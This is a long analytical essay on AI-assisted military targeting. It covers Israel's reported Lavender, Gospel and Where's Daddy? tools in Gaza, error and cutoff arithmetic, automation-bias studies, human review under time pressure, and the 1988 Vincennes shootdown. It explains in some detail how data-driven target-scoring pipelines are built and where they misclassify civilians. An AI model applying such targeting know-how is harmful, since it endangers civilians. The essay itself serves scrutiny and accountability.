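Suppose an army wants to find members of an armed group in a city where fighters wear civilian clothes. It knows 2,000 members by name and holds phone, location and contact data on most other residents. A program can turn this into a target list in four steps:

1. Analysts enter the known members as training examples.
2. The program compares their data with everyone else's and finds features that are more common among the members, such as calls to certain numbers.
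3. It gives every resident a score that depends on how many of these features he shares and how strongly each one is linked to membership.
4. Officers choose a cutoff, and the program lists everyone above it.

Engineers call this *positive-unlabelled learning*. The training data contain confirmed members (the positives) and many people nobody has checked, but no confirmed civilians. The program therefore has little information about civilians who live much as members do. Engineers also cannot calculate the error rate from the training data, so someone has to investigate a sample of the listed people individually.

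Human Rights Watch (2024) found this method in a February 2023 presentation by the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that the unit first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender, the program named in Abraham's title, or another built on the same technology.

Nobody outside the military has a list of the features the software uses to score people. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, gave as examples sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The Jerusalem Post, citing Washington Post interviews, adds that a person's score could also rise if his name appeared in Hamas files.

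### Why civilians can score high

Suppose an ambulance driver has a brother in the armed group. They share an address, phone each other daily and belong to the same family chat. Suppose also that one man in 50 in the district belongs to the armed group, and that each of these three links to a member is three times as common among members as among other men. A program that treats the links as independent evidence multiplies the driver's odds of membership by 27, which gives a probability of about 36 per cent. But all three links exist because the member is his brother. If having a brother in the armed group only triples the odds, the probability is about 6 per cent. A good model can allow for such overlaps, but only if its training data contain enough people like the driver.

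The driver's work raises his score because he talks to the police at night and drives to places that have just been attacked. An aid worker who arranges food convoys with local officials would have a similar pattern of contacts. If the driver bought his phone second-hand from a fighter, the data linked to it may also include the fighter's past activity.

Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant. Viveros Álvarez warns that even a shared school or a mutual acquaintance could lead a program to misclassify someone.

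Some of these errors may have started in the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, as examples of "Hamas operatives". A program trained that way will flag other people who communicate like rescue workers. A better algorithm would flag even more of them, because the error is in the labels and not in the inference.

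War also changes what the features mean. In peacetime, a man who moves house three times in a year and keeps changing his phone may be hiding. By late November 2023, the war had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, according to UN figures, so frequent moves were normal. Unless engineers adjust the model, many civilians will score higher because of the war. No published account establishes whether Israeli engineers made such an adjustment.

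Even a perfect prediction that someone belongs to an armed group would not settle whether attacking them is lawful. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, says in a policy note that only members with a continuous combat function lose their protection for as long as they have that function. A Hamas accountant and a member of a Hamas rocket crew may have similar phone contacts, though only the crew member has a combat function. If there is doubt, the law requires the attacker to presume that the person is protected, but software that uses a cutoff nominates people despite some doubt.

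### The tools reported in Gaza

*Lavender* nominates people as targets. According to Abraham's sources, it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

*The Gospel* (Habsora in Hebrew) nominates buildings and other structures as targets. Less is known about how it works, though Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same learning method. The Washington Post's sources described it as an umbrella system that analysts could query and that took in estimates from Lavender and other programs.

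*Where's Daddy?* tracked the phones of people already on the target list and alerted an officer when one of those people entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm its other technical details.

This last step adds its own errors. A phone's position estimated from nearby masts is too imprecise to place someone in a particular house, and people in a war zone lend, lose and replace their phones. One of the officers, whom Abraham calls B., said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. The program might have scored the original owner correctly, but the bomb hit the house of whoever was carrying the phone.

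A fourth tool tracked more than a million phones to estimate how many residents had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Officers told journalists that it informed their choice of actions and weapons. Counting phones can badly underestimate the number of people at risk. If 400 residents normally carry 200 working phones and a power cut leaves only 20 charged, the block looks 90 per cent empty although nobody has left. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what seemed to be data from this system in the source code of a military website. The population figures matched a census about ten years old.

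The Israeli military had used software to speed up air strikes before this war. According to Sylvia (2025), it first used *Fire Factory*, which processed large amounts of data to plan strikes, in combat in Gaza in 2021.

### The officers' account and the military's denial

The IDF (2024), as the Israeli military calls itself, published a description of Lavender and the Gospel and updated it in October 2026. It also sent a reply to The Guardian, which had received Abraham's findings before publication. The two sides differ on nearly every point that matters for civilians:

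| | The officers | The military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people by their likelihood of being militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Who identified targets | Staff adopted the list of junior militants and checked little except that the person was male | An analyst must examine each target independently, and an authorised officer must approve it |
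| Permitted civilian deaths | A fixed number for each junior militant | Commanders assess every strike individually |
| Strikes on homes | The preferred method, because people were easiest to find there | No policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |

The evidence favours the officers on whether the IDF has used AI to predict who is a terrorist. The IDF told The Guardian that it uses no artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But the head of Unit 8200's AI centre had said in a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023 that his staff rank the results and set a threshold. The Washington Post's sources independently described a score for each person. The denial could still be true if the tool described in the lecture was not Lavender and was no longer in use, but the military has not explained this.

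The military also admits more about the Gospel than about Lavender. It says the Gospel suggests objects that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. According to the AI Incident Database, it acknowledged in November 2023 using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

The dispute over checking targets is harder to resolve. The military cites its standing procedures, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of a war. Both accounts could be accurate if commanders waived the procedures or tolerated breaches. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, but that does not establish how closely anyone examined each one.

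### What the figures add up to

Four of Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that the program was right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists. If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This figure does not include the civilians near them.

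That is a low rate of false alarms for Gaza's population of 2.3 million, about one for every 600 people who were not militants. A small error rate produces many errors when a program searches a large population, as it does with image detectors.

The figure of 3,700 is uncertain, partly because it is based on a sample. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could be between about 7 and 13 per cent by chance alone, which would mean between 2,400 and 5,000 people.

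The definition of a correct result matters more. According to Abraham, staff checked for "affiliation with Hamas". A policeman on the Hamas government's payroll might meet that test without belonging to an armed unit. Legally protected people could then have made up well over 10 per cent of those nominated.

The error rate also depends on the cutoff. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that officers attacked "at a lower threshold" on days when they ran short of targets. Suppose that a high cutoff marks 20,000 people, 5 per cent of them wrongly, and a lower one marks 37,000, 10 per cent wrongly. (The 20,000 and the 5 per cent are invented.) The average error rate only doubles, but 2,700 of the 17,000 people added by the lower cutoff, or 16 per cent, are marked wrongly. A sample taken at the high cutoff would include none of those 17,000 people, so it could not be used to estimate their error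 rate.

Not everyone Lavender marked was necessarily killed, and the officers disagree about how long the army bombed junior militants. One of them, E., said the mass strikes took place only in the first week or two. But the approval to adopt Lavender's lists reportedly came after about two weeks, and another source said the army began tracking everyone on the list some weeks into the war, when its ground brigades entered Gaza. If E. is right, the lists may have led to far fewer strikes than the number of people marked suggests.

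#### Permitted civilian deaths

Two sources said that in the first weeks, officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, which later dropped to five and then rose again. The army reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. One source said that about 300 were authorised in the attack on the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal on 17 October 2023.

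In the US-led campaign against Islamic State, by contrast, the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, according to General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of the operation. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* also found that Israel severely weakened its safeguards for civilians after 7 October, so Abraham's sources are not the only evidence of looser limits.

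These limits can cause far more deaths than the program's errors do. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If 100 strikes on such houses kill everyone inside, and 10 per cent of the marked men are not militants, the dead are 90 militants, 10 wrongly marked men and 1,000 other residents. Without the ten mistaken strikes, 110 of these people would live, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 900 civilians, or 91 per cent of the remaining dead.

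A high share of civilians among the dead is poor evidence that the software was inaccurate. In 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported that an internal Israeli intelligence database indicated a civilian share of 83 per cent, or about five civilians for every militant. Strikes would produce that share if every target were correctly identified and five bystanders died with each one, or if targets were often misidentified and fewer bystanders died. The figure also covers the whole campaign, not only strikes on people whom Lavender had marked.

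Errors could push civilian deaths above the permitted numbers. Abraham's sources said that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household, and that the target was sometimes not at home when the bomb fell. When the target was absent, killing everyone in the house served no military purpose, even by the army's own standard.

### Buildings attacked as "power targets"

Accuracy matters even less for the high-rises, universities, banks and government offices that the Israeli army calls "power targets". According to military statements from 11 October 2023, these made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days of the war. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Several of them said the real aim of such strikes was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas.

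One source said that staff looked for high-rises where they could attribute half a floor to Hamas, and that they used this as an excuse to bring down the building. The air force's chief of staff said that all the attacks had a legitimate military target. Both statements can be true of the same tower, because a real Hamas office on one floor may be a military objective even if the planners care more about destroying the rest of the building.

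Human Rights Watch lists power targets among the structures that the Gospel reportedly identifies. Software that can link almost any building to Hamas is very useful to a commander who wants a reason to attack, and a more accurate program would only find more such links. Suchman emphasises the combination of automated target nomination and permissive rules.

If the officers are right about the aim, the strikes were deliberate attacks on civilian life, not mistakes. They may also have achieved little militarily. A security source said that destroying nine high-rises in 2021 "didn't work" and that more accurate weapons could have hit what Hamas had inside.

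The Israeli military claims that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets. Even if each strike had become safer, the total harm could have risen with the number of strikes.

### Error or policy?

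The word "unintended" does not fit a strike that kills the family of a correctly identified militant when the officer expected those deaths and had permission to cause them. It is harder to judge whether the word fits when the program wrongly marked the man who was targeted, because the army knew that the list included such men but not who they were.

The case for calling his death an error starts with the fact that the officers were looking for fighters. B. thought it "a shame to waste bombs" on the police and rescue workers whom the lower cutoff included. Every method of identifying fighters in civilian clothes makes mistakes. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* argues that 90 per cent accuracy is better than the author would have expected of American forces in Iraq or Afghanistan, though it offers no data for the comparison. B. also trusted a statistical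 method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

A military force can accept the risk of killing people it does not want to kill, and the bombing of Israeli hostages is the clearest evidence of this. In +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a later investigation of strikes on militants underground, an intelligence source admitted that the army had bombed hostages by mistake. Sources also described attacks on fleeing vehicles without specific intelligence about who was inside. Nobody supposes that the army meant to kill the hostages, but its methods could be expected to kill people it had not identified.

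The argument for blaming policy is that somebody chose how many errors to accept. The army measured the error rate, judged it acceptable and, by the officers' account, removed most of the checks that could have reduced it. One officer defended this, saying that checking a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army should be willing to accept the mistakes "and to live with it". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also treats occasional mistakes as inevitable, but finds no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

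Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save expensive ones. These bombs usually destroyed the whole house, so the army was accepting more civilian deaths for targets it considered unimportant and knew were less certain to be militants. An officer who took the error rate seriously would have accepted less risk to civilians in these strikes. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the man is not a militant, the expected military advantage of killing him falls by a tenth and the expected harm to civilians rises.

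The two descriptions apply to different decisions. The officer who approved a strike on the ambulance driver misidentified him, while the commander who set the cutoff and dropped the checks accepted that there would be many such errors. If Abraham's sources are right, "unintended" accurately describes each misidentification but is misleading about the total. Whether anyone is criminally responsible is a separate question that depends on the state of mind the law requires.

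Several kinds of record could show how far the deaths came from policy:

- **Rejected nominations.** The sample suggests that about one marked person in ten was not a militant. Analysts who examined each case independently, as the military's procedures require, should have rejected a similar share. A rejection rate near zero would support the officers' account.
- **Changes to the cutoff.** Logs would show whether officers lowered it when they ran out of targets, and whether anyone measured the error rate again afterwards.
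- **Corrections.** If the army learnt that second-hand phones caused most of the mistakes and added a check on who was carrying the phone, it was treating them as errors. If it kept the same procedure, it had accepted them.
- **Target files.** According to +972 Magazine's sources, these contain the number of civilians likely to die. Individual assessments should produce limits that vary with the importance of the militant. The same limit in thousands of files would indicate approval by category.

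The Israeli military holds these records and has not published them. E. said the mass strikes on junior militants stopped mainly because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and other sources mentioned American pressure. None of them said that the army had found the error rate too high.

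## Human review under time pressure

People approved the strikes in Minab and Gaza, and the United States and Israel both name human approval as the safeguard against software errors. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes defence secretary Pete Hegseth, who told a Senate committee that spring: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions, but Lyngaas notes that it sets no explicit limits on where in the process a force may use AI.

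Human approval prevents a mistaken strike only if the reviewer can recognise a wrongly nominated target and stop the strike. That depends on what the reviewer can see, what else they know, how much time they have and whether they are allowed to refuse. All four become harder to provide as software produces more targets.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an officer has to decide whether to approve a strike on the lorry full of pipes, which the software has labelled "launcher, 72%". If her screen shows only the label, she can't tell that the tubes are too thin for a launcher. She needs to see the film and know how the software got from it to the label. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* argues that every output contains uncertainties, assumptions and biases that the user must understand. For example, an infrared image has no colour, which matters if colour would show that a vehicle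 is civilian. A program may also rest on the assumption that people digging beside a road at night are planting bombs, although road crews in some countries work at night because it is cooler. An officer can ask about such things when she has five targets to approve, but will probably read summaries when she has 500.

The footage may mislead a human reviewer in the same way that it misled the software, so she also needs information from another source. A second drone could look from a lower angle, or a local unit could report that a nearby farm is laying pipes. The supply of these sources doesn't grow with the number of nominated targets. If a force has 20 spare drones and each can inspect 12 sites a day, it can check 240 targets a day, which is nearly all of 250 nominations but less than a quarter of 1,000.

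Comparing sources takes time, and the officer must also be free to act on her doubts. A plan that calls for 1,000 targets on the first day puts pressure on anyone who wants to remove some. If she refuses to approve a strike on a real launcher, it may kill soldiers and her superiors may hear of it, while a mistaken approval may never come to light. Psychologists have found that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make refusal easier, but a commander who is counting targets may blame her more for a harmful refusal than for a harmful approval.

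### Fourteen minutes per target

Ten teams working round the clock have 14,400 minutes a day between them. With 1,000 targets, roughly the pace of the first day in Iran, each target gets about 14 minutes. Working round the clock requires enough people for several shifts. If the teams worked only eight hours a day, they would have less than five minutes per target.

Fourteen minutes is enough to read a short file and look at one or two images, but probably not to request a new image, wait for it and discuss it with a lawyer. The figure is also an average that leaves no spare time, so a team that spends an hour on one doubtful building uses up the time for three others.

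The teams could divide their time unevenly. If they spent 5 minutes on each of 800 clear cases, they would have 52 minutes for each of the other 200. This works if they can tell which cases are doubtful. If they sorted cases by the software's own score, its high-confidence errors would get only 5 minutes of review each, and so might a case with an outdated record like the one in Minab.

One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender said that checks took 20 seconds per target. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

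Staff numbers have fallen along with the time for review. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven Smart System allowed 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Many of those 2,000 presumably moved data around, and losing them does not harm civilians. But some would have looked at the images, and any of them might have asked about a football pitch inside a naval base.

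### Reviewers who rely on the software

Automation bias can make a review much weaker than its length suggests. A reviewer may skip evidence she could easily have opened, because the software is usually right. Or she may see evidence against the software's label and still believe the label. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* includes this second form in its definition of automation bias. More time helps with skipped evidence, but it may do little for a reviewer who has seen the evidence and still deferred to the software.

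Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who checks each one independently and misses 20 per cent of the errors approves 20 wrong targets, while one who relies on the software and misses 80 per cent approves 80. Both sign every file, and the records would list each as the human who made the decision.

Distrust does not solve the problem. Suppose a third reviewer dislikes the software and refuses four nominations in ten without looking closely at any of them. If the first two approve all 900 sound nominations, the results are:

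| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks independently | 20 | 900 | 2% |
| Leans on the software | 80 | 900 | 8% |
| Refuses four in ten at random | 60 | 540 | 10% |

Refusing nominations at random reduces the number of mistaken strikes, as a smaller campaign would, but each remaining strike is as likely to be wrong as before. The force also misses the chance to strike 360 real targets. Reviewers make strikes more accurate only if they refuse wrong nominations more often than correct ones.

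### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) is the largest experiment here on how often people defer to military software. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and used three features, such as the shape of the tail, to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy.

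After five practice rounds with feedback, the participants did ten rounds under time pressure. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture, and some of the features were hidden. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

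People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the range, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know nothing are wary of it and experts are more selective.

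Self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. Harder rounds raised the rate by three to four percentage points, but they had both less time and more hidden features, so the increase can't be attributed to haste alone.

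A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. The task was also too hard for many participants. During practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser with extensive training. The figures are therefore a better measure of reliance on advice than of automation bias.

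### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To test for bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate the risk when the AI is wrong. In a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct during practice against 52 per cent for civilians, but the difference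 in switching rates remained after the model adjusted for this.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets' results may also reflect that they volunteered, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the civilians.

They also changed their answer more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when testing was incomplete (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, but in their experiment the label describing the testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who respond to such labels will do well only if the tests were honest and took place in conditions similar to those the officers face.

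#### Sound advice that people refuse

The same study measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is good. Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, so training seems to have made no difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

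The percentages look too high. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, as the design implies, the 229 recorded refusals would make up almost nine in ten of those trials. The count probably includes trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an answer can reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the software.

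Too much distrust of software is still a danger. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct indication that an aircraft was a civilian airliner and shot it down. If a force trains its reviewers only to doubt software, they may therefore dismiss some warnings that would have saved civilians.

#### From the experiment to the targeting cell

The cadets' low error rate would probably not hold in a real campaign. They gave their own answer before they heard the AI's, whereas an analyst who opens a nomination usually sees the label first. They looked at ten pictures in a survey that took about 12 minutes, so it did not test how people perform after reviewing hundreds of targets on a night shift. In the rounds that counted, every feature they needed was at least partly visible, but a reviewer in the Minab case would have needed information that was not in the target record.

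About half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, which gave people a reason to stay alert if they noticed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more such errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. A program that is right nine times out of ten produces fewer wrong nominations than a less accurate one, but a reviewer may catch a smaller share of them.

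In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined incidents involving Tesla's driving software, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. They warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make even obvious errors.

### When a second check helps

According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the best designs against automation bias make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations from the software may increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

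A second reviewer is one way to get independent verification. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors, for unrelated reasons, and either can stop a strike, only 4 of 100 wrong nominations get past both. But with the same staff, adding a second check cuts the time for each review from about 14 minutes to 7. If that raises each reviewer's miss rate to 40 per cent, 16 wrong nominations pass, which is slightly better than the 20 that one unhurried reviewer would let through. At 50 per cent, 25 pass, which is worse than with one reviewer. The second check helps only if the miss rate stays below about 45 per cent.

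Those figures hold only if the reviewers make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both watch the same footage. Showing the second reviewer different evidence, such as footage from another angle, would help more than adding a third person at the same screen. It also helps if she records her own view before she sees the software's label or her colleague's decision. Otherwise she may take her colleague's signature as proof that somebody has already checked the target.

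A force short of staff could reserve the second check for fixed targets, which can wait a day.

### The warning in Washington

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their concern that reviewers may have too little information, time or ability to challenge what a system proposes. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, with none representing the Pentagon.

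A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials. The lawmakers expressed concern that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it well, and that this may have led to faulty operations.

The military was making its case for the software before the hearing. In Fox News' *Pentagon moving to ensure human control*, a 2023 interview, Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said that image recognition could reduce many hours of watching video to 45 minutes. She wanted software to "help us make a better decision", with a human always making the final one. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, a job that Maven now does in one. On this view, better tools give officers more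 time to think because they spend less of it on tasks such as copying coordinates.

Whether she does depends on how many targets the force adds. Suppose that before the software arrived, staff needed 120 minutes to prepare each target and 24 minutes to check it. Ten teams working round the clock could then handle 100 targets a day. The software cuts preparation to 5 minutes:

| Targets per day | Preparation per target | Time left to check each one |
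|---|---|---|
| 100, before the software | 120 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 100, with the software | 5 minutes | 139 minutes |
| About 500, with the software | 5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1,000, with the software | 5 minutes | About 9 minutes |

With these invented figures, the military's account is correct for up to about 500 targets a day, and the witnesses' account is correct for higher numbers. A force could attack five times as many targets without shortening its checks, which is a large benefit. If it attacks ten times as many, each check is less than half as long as before, even though the software works as promised.

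Moore's example of using AI to find suspicious shipments around Iran suits her argument well. The AI learns what normal traffic looks like and flags ships that depart from it. A navy can follow a flagged ship for days or search it before using force, so a false alarm does little harm. The opening of the 2026 war was closer to the last row of the table.

Whether an officer stops a mistaken strike depends on the information available as well as the time for review. An officer with 139 minutes and only a ten-year-old record to read will still approve the strike on the school, while one with 9 minutes and a recent photograph of children in the yard would probably stop it.

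### What an approval proves

A log entry with a name and a time shows that a reviewer approved a strike. The entry would look the same whether she studied the footage, glanced at the label or clicked through a batch of targets at the end of a shift. To establish that she judged the target, investigators would need to know which evidence she opened, how long she looked at it and what she could have done if she had doubts.

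A reviewer's record of refusals would help show whether she catches errors, but she could also have a high refusal rate if she refused at random. A force could learn more by inserting target nominations it knows to be wrong into her queue, with no possibility of a strike, and counting how many she refuses. If she approves 16 out of 20, she has missed 80 per cent of the inserted errors.

A legal requirement for human approval has the same weakness. A bill introduced in July 2026, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would forbid intentionally lethal strikes by AI-enabled weapons without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to a press release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Human decision-makers were involved in the strike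 on the school in Minab, so a rule that required only their presence would have allowed it. The sponsors also want "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is harder to verify. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed that lawmakers ask defence officials how they use AI for targeting and what protects civilians from it.

Perhaps checking targets one by one is the wrong model. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every step. It proposes that commanders instead direct machines somewhat as they direct subordinates, by stating the purpose of an operation, setting limits and an acceptable level of risk, and trusting them to carry it out. The paper is about military robots, but the idea also describes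 what happens when nobody has time to examine 1,000 nominated targets.

A commander who approves a target list as a whole is still judging how many wrong targets on it she will accept. She can only do this responsibly if somebody has measured the error rate in the place where she is fighting. A commander also trusts a human subordinate partly because he can notice when an order no longer fits the facts. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" on whether machines meet several of the principles behind command based on such trust.

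## Air defences that fire on the wrong aircraft

The crew of an air-defence ship or battery often can't leave a doubtful target until the next day, as an officer with a list of fixed targets can, because the object on their radar may be a missile that will arrive within a minute. This is why engineers automated air defence decades before armed forces used neural networks to find vehicles. Investigators also know an unusual amount about its errors, because some of these systems record radar detections and operators' actions.

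### How a radar track becomes a target

A radar sends out pulses and measures the echoes. When successive echoes fit the path of a single object, a computer joins them into a *track*, a numbered record of the object's position, height, course and speed. The computer or an operator then compares the track with rules for identifying objects. For instance, an object that dives steeply towards the battery at high speed may fit the rules for a missile.

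An aircraft's movement alone often doesn't show whether it is civilian or military. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, while Iranian F-14 fighters on patrol flew at 350 to 400, so an aircraft tracked at 360 knots could be either.

Crews therefore also use *identification friend or foe* (IFF). The ship or battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft automatically replies with a code. Some types of reply, called modes, are for military aircraft only. Civilian aircraft reply in Mode III, but military aircraft can use it too, and the US Navy had seen Iranian military aircraft do so while following airline routes, so a civilian code does not prove that an aircraft is harmless. Transponders can also fail, so an aircraft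 that does not reply is not necessarily hostile.

While the crew collects more evidence, the aircraft keeps coming closer. At 380 knots it covers more than six nautical miles a minute. If a ship detects it 47 nautical miles away and it might carry missiles with a range of 13 nautical miles, the crew has a little over five minutes before the aircraft could fire. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second covers 60 kilometres in a minute.

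### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies tracks and recommends which to engage, but a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and fires at any track that meets its rules unless somebody stops it.

The modes differ most when the operator is distracted or unsure. If she does nothing, a real attacker may get through in the semi-automatic mode, while in the automatic mode the system may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

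One ship can use automatic and human control at the same time. On the morning the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, one of its short-range guns was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. The long-range missiles that destroyed the aircraft needed several human actions to fire, including the captain turning a key.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and displays, detected the plane almost at once. About seven minutes later, two missiles hit the plane, an Airbus, and killed all 290 people on board.

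Investigators compared the Aegis tapes with what the crew had reported:

| | Aegis data at launch | The crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Civilian code throughout the flight | Military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Height | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, about three nautical miles from its centre line | Off the usual route and moving into an attack position |

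#### What the crew believed

The F-14 label probably came from another aircraft's IFF reply. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area his equipment monitored for replies did not follow the track and had to be moved by hand. It stayed around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so he could have received the code of a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen. Aegis itself never linked the military code to the airliner's track.

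The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, an officer's assistant who kept the air picture up to date, repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the same figures in front of him but passed on the reports without checking them. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with.

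Navy medical specialists suggested as an explanation "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he expects. Faulty memory also played a part. One man recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the inquiry traced to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, but the system then switched to 4131, the number used by a nearby US frigate, the Sides. The computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When the captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

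The 1988 inquiry ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships. But its timeline lists an object numbered 4474 that was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew reported. The later explanation, that a reused track number misled the captain, is therefore plausible. If it is right, training the crew to cope with stress would not have removed that danger.

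#### What the procedures allowed

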